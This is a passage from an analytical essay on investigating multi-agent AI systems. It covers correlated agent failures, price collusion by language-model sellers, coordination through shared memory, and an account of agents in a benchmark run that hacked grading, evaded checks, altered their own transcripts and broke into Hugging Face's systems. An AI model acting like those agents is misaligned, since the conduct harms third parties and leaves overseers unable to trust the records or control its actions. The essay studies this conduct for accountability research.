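$$\frac{\text{identifier}}{2^{128}} < \frac{1}{3}$$

When each agent had its own identifier, the groups did about as well as if every agent had chosen independently with a probability of one third. When all four shared an identifier, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The group's loss was more than three times what independent choices would produce. Identical prompts alone didn't have this effect on Sol. Without any identifier, 39% of its groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected.

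Each agent still took part at about the right rate, so an auditor who checked the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. The cause was in every agent's log but would be easy to overlook. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of the others reduced the problem, but 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous.

The battery team has a similar weakness if its researcher and checker run on the same model. Suppose the model misreads 1% of clear test reports and 90% of confusing ones, and one report in ten is confusing. It then misreads about 10% of reports overall. Because the two agents mostly fail on the same confusing reports, both misread the same report about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% if their mistakes were independent. The checker's approval is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

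Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that correlated failures are a reason to monitor agents with a model from a different family. This may help less than hoped, because models from different families can also behave alike. OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, on a set of identifiers that Ezaki and colleagues had chosen to reveal the models' rules.

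### Prices and public listings

Agents can also react to what others leave in their shared environment. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board.

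Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't establish it. Sellers with identical costs can also charge the same price because of strong competition, so the price level matters too. Anthropic doesn't report that level for the version without private channels.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) compares prices set by two GPT-4 agents with the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, both received the two prices and their own firm's sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and the prompts didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also an AI. Prices settled above the competitive level. With one version of the prompt, total profits came close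 to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

In runs with that prompt, the agents seemed to reward high prices and punish low ones. When the rival's price was $1 higher in one round, an agent's price tended to be about 10 cents higher in the next, compared with 2 cents under the other prompt. Fish and colleagues then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by a similar amount. This is good evidence that an agent's written plans affect its prices, but it doesn't test whether the agents influence each other, because the researchers didn't change the rival's price.

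Newer studies suggest that high prices depend heavily on circumstances. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, with ten runs for each market size. Groups of two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion and groups of four took 542, while groups of five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. The agents ran on one fairly small open-weight model, so these results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's results for up to eight agents.

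Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms end up pricing near cost in this market. Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a price every round and received the raw history, including the rival's prices. When agents instead received summaries of their own past profits, and only occasionally issued a new set of probabilities for different prices, their prices moved towards the competitive level. These set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices. But it does mean that, to predict the outcome, an investigator needs to know what market history each agent received and in what form, as well as the model and the prompt.

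### How to separate common cause from influence

Two agents choose between A and B many times. In the first scenario, they don't communicate, but half of their contexts lead each agent to pick A with probability 0.9, and the other half lead each to pick A with probability 0.1. In the second, one agent picks at random, and the other sees the choice and copies it 82% of the time.

| | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Second picks B if someone forces the first to pick B |
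|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 41% | 41% | 18% | 50% |
| Influence | 41% | 41% | 18% | 82% |

The records of their choices have exactly the same statistics. To tell the scenarios apart, an investigator has to change what one agent does, keep everything else the same and see whether the other agent responds. In symbols, the first agent influences the second if, for some choice a,

$$P(Y_2 \mid do(Y_1 = a),\, x) \neq P(Y_2 \mid x)$$

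where Y₁ and Y₂ are the agents' choices, x is everything else that the second agent receives, and "do" means that the investigator sets the choice instead of merely observing it.

An investigator who has the agents' full contexts can start with a check that takes less work. If one agent, run alone many times in a given context, picks A 90% of the time and B otherwise, two unconnected copies should agree 82% of the time. If the real pair agreed 99% of the time in that context, something else must link them. That link might still be a common cause, such as a shared random seed, since copies with the same context and seed will normally agree every time.

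An experiment on shared files shows how to cut a suspected channel. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents that didn't know about one another. Each agent could save named values in a store that the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up those of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

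The researchers compared a store that all four agents shared with private stores that looked the same to each agent. They used the same prompts and tools in both cases. Both GPT-6 Astra agents reported the right product in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store and in none with private stores. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 successful runs with the shared store and none with private stores.

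The agents saved their intermediate results in every run, even when nobody else could read them. Similar training and prompts may explain why both did this, but only the shared store explains how each got the number it lacked. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy, a term from research on how termites build nests.

The coordination also depended on an ordinary instruction that didn't mention other agents. When the prompt included "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one Astra agent read another's entry in all 50 runs, compared with one run when it didn't. An investigator looking for instructions to cooperate would probably overlook this instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and turned a shared software cache into a message board.

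Reading another agent's entry isn't always coordination, however. In 17 of 50 runs of one version of the experiment, GPT-5 nano agents read values that other agents had written, mostly because two agents had chosen the same name for their notes, such as "calc", and one had overwritten the other's. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only entries under names that the reading agent hadn't used, 2 of the 17 runs remained. Their counts also don't show whether an agent wrote an entry for another agent to find.

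### Testing for information that no single agent carries

Some statistical tests look for coordination in the behaviour of a whole group. Suppose two agents each guess 10 or 20 at random, and they succeed if their guesses add up to 30. Anyone who knows only one guess can say no more than that the chance of success is 50%, but someone who knows both can say whether they succeeded. Information theorists call this synergy, meaning information that several variables provide together but not separately. If X₁ and X₂ are the guesses and S is success, then

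$$I(X_1;S) = I(X_2;S) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;S) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

These two agents aren't coordinating. The synergy comes from the rules of the game, which make success depend on both guesses. A useful test therefore has to check for more than this kind of synergy, such as whether the agents' present behaviour, taken together, predicts what the group will do next.

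In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied tests of this kind to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents knew only their own past guesses and whether the total had been too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth, so it helped if some adjusted more than others. Riedl ran 200 groups with a plain prompt, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

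One of the tests computes

$$S_{\text{macro}} = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here V is the group's total error in a round, and X is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the ten agents' separate predictions do when added together. A negative score doesn't rule out synergy, because the sum counts information more than once if several agents carry it. Other tests examined pairs and triples of agents.

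Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any stable roles, and rearranging the rounds disrupts how the agents' guesses line up over time. After correction, the scores were above zero for all three prompts. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance alone.

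Triples of agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about others. Agents given that prompt also differed most consistently from one another. But a third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already predicted, so the test found little that needed three agents at once. Groups given that prompt also weren't significantly more successful than groups given the other prompts.

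Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the study shows that the prompt changed the pattern. The scores can't show how the pattern arose, because every agent received the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, a common cause that all the agents' guesses had helped produce. Riedl checked the results against simulated groups without coordination, but makes no causal claim from the scores beyond the order of events. To test for influence, a researcher could give one agent false feedback and see how the others' later guesses changed.

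Synergy is not evidence of sophisticated thought or a shared intention either, since Riedl notes that it also arises in very simple systems. The study used only one task, and its main tests reduced each guess to high or low because there were too few rounds to estimate anything finer.

### Putting the records together

An individualist can reasonably reply that even if the pattern is in no single agent's record, an investigator can compute it from all the records and the environment together. Riedl's scores are computed entirely from the agents' guesses and the target. In the shared-store experiment, an investigator with a complete log of reads and writes can see exactly when the number 34 passed from one agent to the other. Ezaki and colleagues measured single agents first and used those measurements to closely predict the losses of new groups with shared identifiers.

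This reply works for any pattern we can calculate from individual behaviour, although whether the pattern is also a fact about the group is a separate question. But the investigator needs a record of the agents' shared surroundings as well as their messages, and has to know which records to compare. For example, an investigator would not normally think to check whether four agents had the same identifier.

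Some comparisons also require new runs with a channel closed or one agent's behaviour changed. When competing sellers own the agents, each seller's log could show an agent sensibly responding to the market, so a regulator would need all the logs to find out whether the agents were jointly keeping prices high.

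## Transcripts too long for people to read

An investigator who has all the logs still has to read them. In the battery case, the checker's whole run was 6,240 tokens long, which a person could read in about 20 minutes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among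 those 198.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared server that supplied software packages, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. They soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the grading software would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include this check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

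OpenAI then invited outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is the best-documented attempt to use records to explain what a large group of agents did. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

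### The records and their gaps

About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. The investigators received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chains of thought.

One person could read the messages alone in about seven weeks, at 15 seconds for each of the 63,000 or so that weren't files. But they make little sense in isolation. The first was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its author wanted ideas because the weakness it had to use produced output that no other part of the program consumed.

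Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model, or similar ones, working on similar tasks. To interpret a message, however, the investigators needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. They initially took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

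At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected because they showed signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI's tests suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time an AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely source of another six.

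The investigators concluded that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services, but probably much less. Some of the agents' containers had reset, which erased an estimated 3–4% of activity from both the transcripts and the agents' memory. One agent found messages it didn't remember sending. Some transcripts also ended before the agent stopped working.

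Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every change the investigators found was small and obvious. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. If entries a and b in a transcript have known times, the estimate for an entry k between them is

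$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose entry 100 happened at 14:00 and entry 140 at 14:10. The formula puts entry 120 at 14:05. But if entry 101 was a command that ran for eight minutes, entry 120 happened at about 14:09.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to occur close together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any, where estimates could be hours off. The method can show which morning a technique spread through the group, but it may not show which of two agents discovered it first.

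### Sixty-six working years

OpenAI removed the exact lengths of the transcripts from the published report, so any estimate of the reading time needs assumptions. Suppose the average transcript has two million tokens. Suppose also that a person reads 330 tokens a minute, or about 250 words, and works 2,000 hours a year. Then

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{330 \times 60} \approx 131{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 66 \text{ working years}$$

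| Assumed average length | Time to read one transcript | Time to read all 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 51 hours | 33 working years |
| 2 million tokens | 101 hours | 66 working years |
| 5 million tokens | 253 hours | 164 working years |

The middle row may underestimate the reading time, because METR describes the transcripts as often "many millions of tokens" long. The assumed reading speed also suits ordinary prose better than clipped notes about computer security.

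Adding readers would shorten the reading time, but it would help less with understanding what happened. About 2,700 people could finish in six eight-hour days, but each would have read less than half of one transcript. They would then have to explain to one another how hundreds of agents had affected each other.

Sampling can replace complete reading when a behaviour is common. The investigators checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. The true share is therefore probably between 17% and 48%. Rare behaviour is much harder to sample. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening. If each was in a different transcript, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 7% to 13% chance of including one or more of them.

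Only a machine could read everything in the time available. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read the 2.6 billion tokens assumed above in under seven minutes.

### AI agents as readers

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, in three stages:

1. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, the model went through every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
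2. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding text and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read reports and checked selected passages themselves.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A person would need about 33 hours to read a thousand pages of 500 words each, a large part of a six-day investigation. The reports were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis of large joint projects or of how agents organised themselves into teams.

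Precision and recall measure how well such a reader works. Precision is the share of the events it reports that are real, and recall is the share of real events that it reports. The search for agents that considered alerting people returned ten cases, of which three to six were real, so its precision was between 30% and 60%. Its recall is unknown. In the early attempt to trace 15 messages to their authors, the investigators' search found three authors, and OpenAI's more detailed search of the same transcripts found six. The investigators' search therefore missed at least half of the authors it could have found, although 15 messages is a small sample.

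The later result, 93 out of 100, was much better. The transcripts were more complete by then, and the investigators had told the AI agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed. The task also had a definite answer, because a transcript either contains the action that posted a message or doesn't.

AI agents seem to be less reliable at deciding what matters. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar contrast at AI companies, where agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. Even on the much shorter traces in TraceElephant, GPT-4o usually picked the wrong step as the cause of a failure.

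Some of the errors in the Hugging Face investigation were plain mistakes. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A general search for deception missed the altered transcripts, which a narrower search later found. Results also depended on the search criteria. Strict criteria showed that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own records, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

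Errors of judgement may be more serious. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

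The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that this made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive. Collecting more examples wouldn't correct such a bias if the same model selected and summarised them all.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents. Nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer could have provided a partial check.

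### Why spot checks were not enough

When an AI reader reports an event, an investigator can check the report against the transcript. Even this took time, because short passages were hard to interpret without the surrounding text. When the AI reader reports nothing, the investigator has no passage to start from, so the only direct check is to read whole transcripts.

Suppose the investigators had read 30 random transcripts in full and found that the AI had missed no events of a particular kind. A standard rule of thumb is that if something never occurs in n random cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. The AI could therefore still have missed such an event in up to 10% of the transcripts, or 130 of them. Reading 30 transcripts of two million tokens each would take one person a year and a half. To lower the limit to 1%, the investigators would have to read 300 transcripts, which would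 take one person 15 years.

They still thought it was right to delegate the reading. They believed that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had enough time, and they considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible. They also got somewhat better results by improving their instructions as they worked. Their conclusion is reasonable, but delegating the reading means that some of the report's statements deserve more trust than others. A quoted passage is strong evidence that an agent wrote those words, while the accuracy of a statement that something rarely or never happened depends on how much GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

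Hugging Face had used AI agents in the same way to investigate its side of the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of days, but it doesn't give an error rate. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. METR's investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

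Hugging Face's log recorded what the attacking agents had done, but the company didn't know which model they were running on. The agents' reasons for attacking were in OpenAI's transcripts.

OpenAI also used AI to review millions of earlier training and test runs, and it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. If that monitor includes those improvements, the claim is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

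### Limits of time, access and records

The investigators established the outline of the incident with confidence. They could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they identified the agents behind the main discoveries. They relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details. Quotations from several runs are strong evidence that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. The estimate that about 700 agents took part comes from an AI search of the transcripts, so the exact number is less certain than the scale.

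The investigators were less sure why the agents joined. An AI agent analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and gave each one or more labels. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grading software or access to it, and 21 as seeking to help other agents or the group. They had no time to check the labels carefully. Chains of thought can also leave out what influenced a decision, so even accurate labels describe only the reasons the agents wrote down.

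Some questions remained open because the investigators ran out of time, and others because the records were missing or OpenAI hadn't given them access.

| Open question | Main obstacle | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Are the labels for the agents' motives accurate? | Time | Careful reading of the 100 transcripts |
| How much did coordination help the agents, and how much did it distract them? | Time | Closer reading and new experiments |
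| What did agents do in the periods that resets erased? | Missing records | Other logs, if any exist |
| Did an agent alter a record without leaving a trace? | Unreliable records | A separate copy that agents couldn't reach |
| Would the agents have behaved worse in other circumstances? | Access | Permission to run the research model |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | Access | Training records |

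Even checking the agents' motives would be slow, because one person would need about five years to read 100 two-million-token transcripts in full. An investigator could, however, start with the passages around each agent's decision to join.

Agents used an earlier message board in June. OpenAI told the investigators that it erased those messages when it replaced the server on 6 July, but its technical report says it preserved the old server's storage, so some of them may survive. OpenAI copied the July board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the messages. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

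OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights, so they couldn't change a message and replay the agents that received it, the way UK AISI did with Mythos 5.

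METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

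Other researchers can't check the reading either. The transcripts stayed with OpenAI, which let the investigators publish only 30 excerpts from the original chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They added some episodes to the report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look up the originals. If OpenAI kept the transcripts and shared them, another group could have a better model read them and find what GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

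## What the gaps mean for individual-level and group-level explanation

Better record-keeping would close some of the gaps in the evidence about multi-agent systems, but others would remain even if operators stored everything.

| What an investigator may lack | Grade of access | Would better engineering supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs, memory edits, permissions, order of events | Often not recorded | Yes, for future runs |
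| Another firm's logs, a provider's hidden reasoning | Recorded, but by someone else | No, that takes permission, a contract or a law |
| Activations | Recoverable | It already does, given the full text and the weights |
| What one run would have done after a different message | Recoverable in part | Partly, with stored seeds and a realistic substitute for the outside world |
| Whether agents influenced each other or had a common cause | Recoverable in part | Partly, with logs of their shared surroundings and new experiments |
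| Reasons that an agent never wrote down | Recoverable as numbers, not understood | Only if interpretability improves |
| The contents of a thousand long transcripts | Recorded, not understood | Only if machines do most of the reading |

Missing inputs and seeds are practical problems and fairly easy to fix. Ownership is also a practical problem, but engineers can't solve it. When the information exists but nobody has understood it, the problem is harder to classify, because the information may be impossible for anyone to understand.

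### What complete transparency would require

Philosophers of science know this problem from computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no human can examine and justify every step.

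On this definition, opacity depends on who is investigating and which elements are relevant. The checker's activations are opaque to the battery company only until someone recomputes them, so their opacity isn't essential. The Hugging Face transcripts, which might take one person 66 years to read, are essentially opaque to any single reader, but perhaps not to a machine. To find out why the battery report was wrong, the company needs only the bits that made a difference among the 65 billion in the checker's activations, but investigators often can't identify those until the end. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which suits AI teams better than a yes-or-no test. For example, storing a seed makes a run a little less opaque, even if most of the model is still not understood.

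In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel criticises Humphreys for treating speed as part of the problem. Even a simple calculation runs too fast for a person to follow, but the person can read the log afterwards. Checking is infeasible because of the program's size and complexity. Creel also argues that following every step would not be enough, and distinguishes three kinds of transparency. The last column applies them to the checker.

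| Kind of transparency | What someone knows | In the checker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the system follows | The rule that decides whether a draft gets approval |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | How the weights and the agent software produce the rule |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware | The text it received, the rounding, the random number 0.42 |

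Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. Telescopes carried by balloons can record false data when cosmic rays flip bits in their electronics, and nobody could discover this by studying the program. Even people who have the program may miss its mistakes. Cosmologists found coding errors in popular software only when they ran the same model in two packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results.

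Neural networks are Creel's clearest example of the difference between tracing a process and understanding it. With the weights and the input, a researcher can follow the response of every artificial neuron and predict how the network will classify an image, but may still not know why the network classifies it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency, even though people know exactly how its learning procedure works.

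Logs and replays mainly provide run transparency. A weights file provides some structural transparency, and interpretability researchers are trying to provide the rest, as well as functional transparency. Complete transparency would require all three kinds for every agent.

Creel doesn't discuss teams of agents, but the scheme extends to them naturally. The battery team's algorithm is the procedure that turns a client's question into an answer, and describing it means describing the team's division of labour, including the job that no agent had. If Creel is right that someone can trace every step and still miss the algorithm, then someone could understand all three agents separately and still miss that division of labour.

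Humphreys makes a similar point with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and a person would still have to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Humphreys adds that agent-based simulations often need new large-scale descriptions, because the patterns appear only when the simulation runs.

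Investigators will probably need group-level concepts even if they have perfect records. An individualist can accept this. The temperature of water is just a fact about the motion of its molecules, even if investigators need the concept of temperature to find a pattern in a record of that motion.

### From missing records to groups

Gaps in the records of individual agents are not evidence that an explanation has to refer to the group. If the checker's input is missing, the company doesn't know whether the checker received the version number, but it has learned nothing about whether the team had beliefs or goals of its own. On List's account, the reason to believe in a group agent is that treating the collective as an agent explains what it does, and a gap in the log doesn't show this.

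Defenders of group-level explanation usually have reasons for it besides the gaps in the record. Yan, Nardin and colleagues argue in *Perspectives on the Explanation of Organizations in Multi-Agent Systems* that explaining each agent separately can't explain what a collective does. In their example, an organisation's productivity falls. One operator postponed a task and a manager followed a new procedure, but neither meant to lower productivity. This is a fair objection to explanations that cite only what each member intended. It is weaker against individualists who also cite how the members' actions combined, as agent-based modellers do.

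Another objection is that group-level claims rest on the same incomplete records. To show that the division of labour left nobody responsible for matching the report to the product, the company has to read what the planner told the researcher and the checker. If those instructions are missing, it loses both the group-level explanation and the individual-level one.

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, describe software that produces explanations for developers, designers and users from a single set of logs. It builds the more abstract explanations from the more detailed ones. The prototype explains only single agents, though they hope to extend it to whole organisations. In such a system, an event missing from the logs can't appear in an explanation at any level.

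The parity isn't perfect, because some facts about groups are recorded separately. Yan, Nardin and colleagues distinguish an organisation's specification, which sets out its goals, roles and rules in advance, from its state while it runs. If the battery company had written down who was responsible for what, that document would remain even if every transcript were lost. It would show how the team was supposed to work, though not necessarily how it did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such document, since OpenAI had intended them to work alone.

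A regulator who knows the sellers' costs and the demand for their products can calculate that prices in a market are above the competitive level without any transcripts from the sellers' agents. The regulator then has good evidence of a group-level pattern but almost none about how it arose, so can't yet tell whether the agents colluded or a common cause led them all to charge high prices.

### When 5% of the agents leave no record

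A stronger reply to the parity objection is that group-level claims can survive missing records better than individual-level ones. This example combines the round numbers from the Hugging Face incident with an invented gap. An investigator has records of 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined an attack, but 5% of all the agents left no record. The total was therefore about 1,263 agents (1,200 divided by 0.95), so about 63 are missing from the records.

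| What the 63 missing agents did | Total that joined | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| None joined | 700 | 55% |
| All joined | 763 | 60% |

The true share must lie between these figures. In general, if a fraction m of the agents is missing and a share s of the observed agents joined, then

$$(1-m)\,s \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; (1-m)\,s + m$$

The two limits differ by at most m, whatever caused the gap, even if agents erased their records because they had joined. The investigator can therefore be certain that more than half of the agents took part.

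The investigator can't be nearly as confident about how it happened. In the actual incident, METR found that agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. A message that passes on such a method can matter more than hundreds of later ones. In the illustration, the decisive message might have come from one of the 63 missing agents, in which case studying the other 1,200 would not recover it.

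A chain of messages is even more vulnerable. Suppose an idea passed through ten agents before it reached the one that acted on it. If each agent's record had an independent 5% chance of being missing, the investigator would have the whole chain with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For a chain of 20 agents, the probability falls to 0.36. In practice, losses are probably not independent, because one reset or deleted folder can remove several records at once. Even so, reconstructing a long history clearly depends more on which records happen to survive than estimating a percentage does.

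This is a real advantage, but claims have it because they are coarse, not because they are about groups. "Between 55% and 60% of the agents joined" is a count of individuals, so an individualist can use it too. Baumann and Starnini's response function, which gives the chance that one agent shares a post, is an individual-level result, and losing a random 5% of their measurements would hardly change it.

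A single missing message, however, can overturn some group-level claims. The claim that nobody on the battery team had the job of matching the report to the product is false if a lost message assigned it. The claim that a group had a single leader could be wrong for the same reason. Averaging also does little to offset missing data in small groups. If one of the loan committee's three ballots is missing and the other two disagree, nobody can tell what the majority decided.

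The calculation also requires knowing how much is missing. METR estimated its coverage from messages on the main board, so the estimate leaves out agents that communicated only elsewhere. Without an upper bound on the number of unseen agents, an investigator can't draw any certain conclusion about the whole group from 700 out of 1,200.

### If nothing were missing

Now suppose that the battery company has every record and understands all of it. Some philosophers think a group-level explanation would still add something.

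Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, attack the common assumption that a finer-grained explanation is always better. They attribute it to the social theorists Michael Taylor and Jon Elster; Elster called more detail "an end in itself". Their alternative is program explanation, and the standard example is a closed flask that cracks when the water in it is boiled. A particular molecule struck the glass at a weak point and broke the first bond, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit would say that the temperature programmed for the crack, while the molecule produced it.

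The temperature explains why the flask would have broken even if that molecule had gone elsewhere, which someone who knew only about the molecule might not realize. In the battery case, the company can trace the wrong answer to a checker that had a 0.70 probability of approving and a random number of 0.42. That account is correct, but it doesn't show whether another checker would have made the same mistake. If nobody had the job of matching the report to the product, another checker, perhaps on another model, probably would have.

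Individualists have two good replies. One is that the extra information is available at their own level. The company can say that any agent with the checker's instructions would probably approve the draft. This is a claim about agents and what they have read, and Watkins's doctrine allows it. The other reply is that leaving out details does not in itself make an explanation better. Individualists could give a longer explanation that includes all the details, and also say which of them made no difference.

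Jackson and Pettit can agree with the individualist about what caused the crack, because they don't claim that the temperature pushes on the glass in addition to the molecules. They disagree with the individualist about what a person needs to know to understand the crack. For the battery team, the individualist's restatement seems to work, because a single omission in the planner's instructions accounts for the pattern. The restatement works less well if the same pattern can arise in many ways that have little in common.

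List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, make this the dividing line. They propose a reconciliation, in which individualists are right that political events result from what individuals think and do, and holists are right that some regularities need a higher-level explanation. A regularity needs one when it is robust to changes in how individuals realise it. In a simple probabilistic version, let G be a property of the group, r any particular way for individuals to bring G about, and E the outcome. The group-level explanation is the better one if

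$$P(E \mid r) \approx P(E \mid G) \text{ for every } r, \qquad P(E \mid \text{not } G) \ll P(E \mid G)$$

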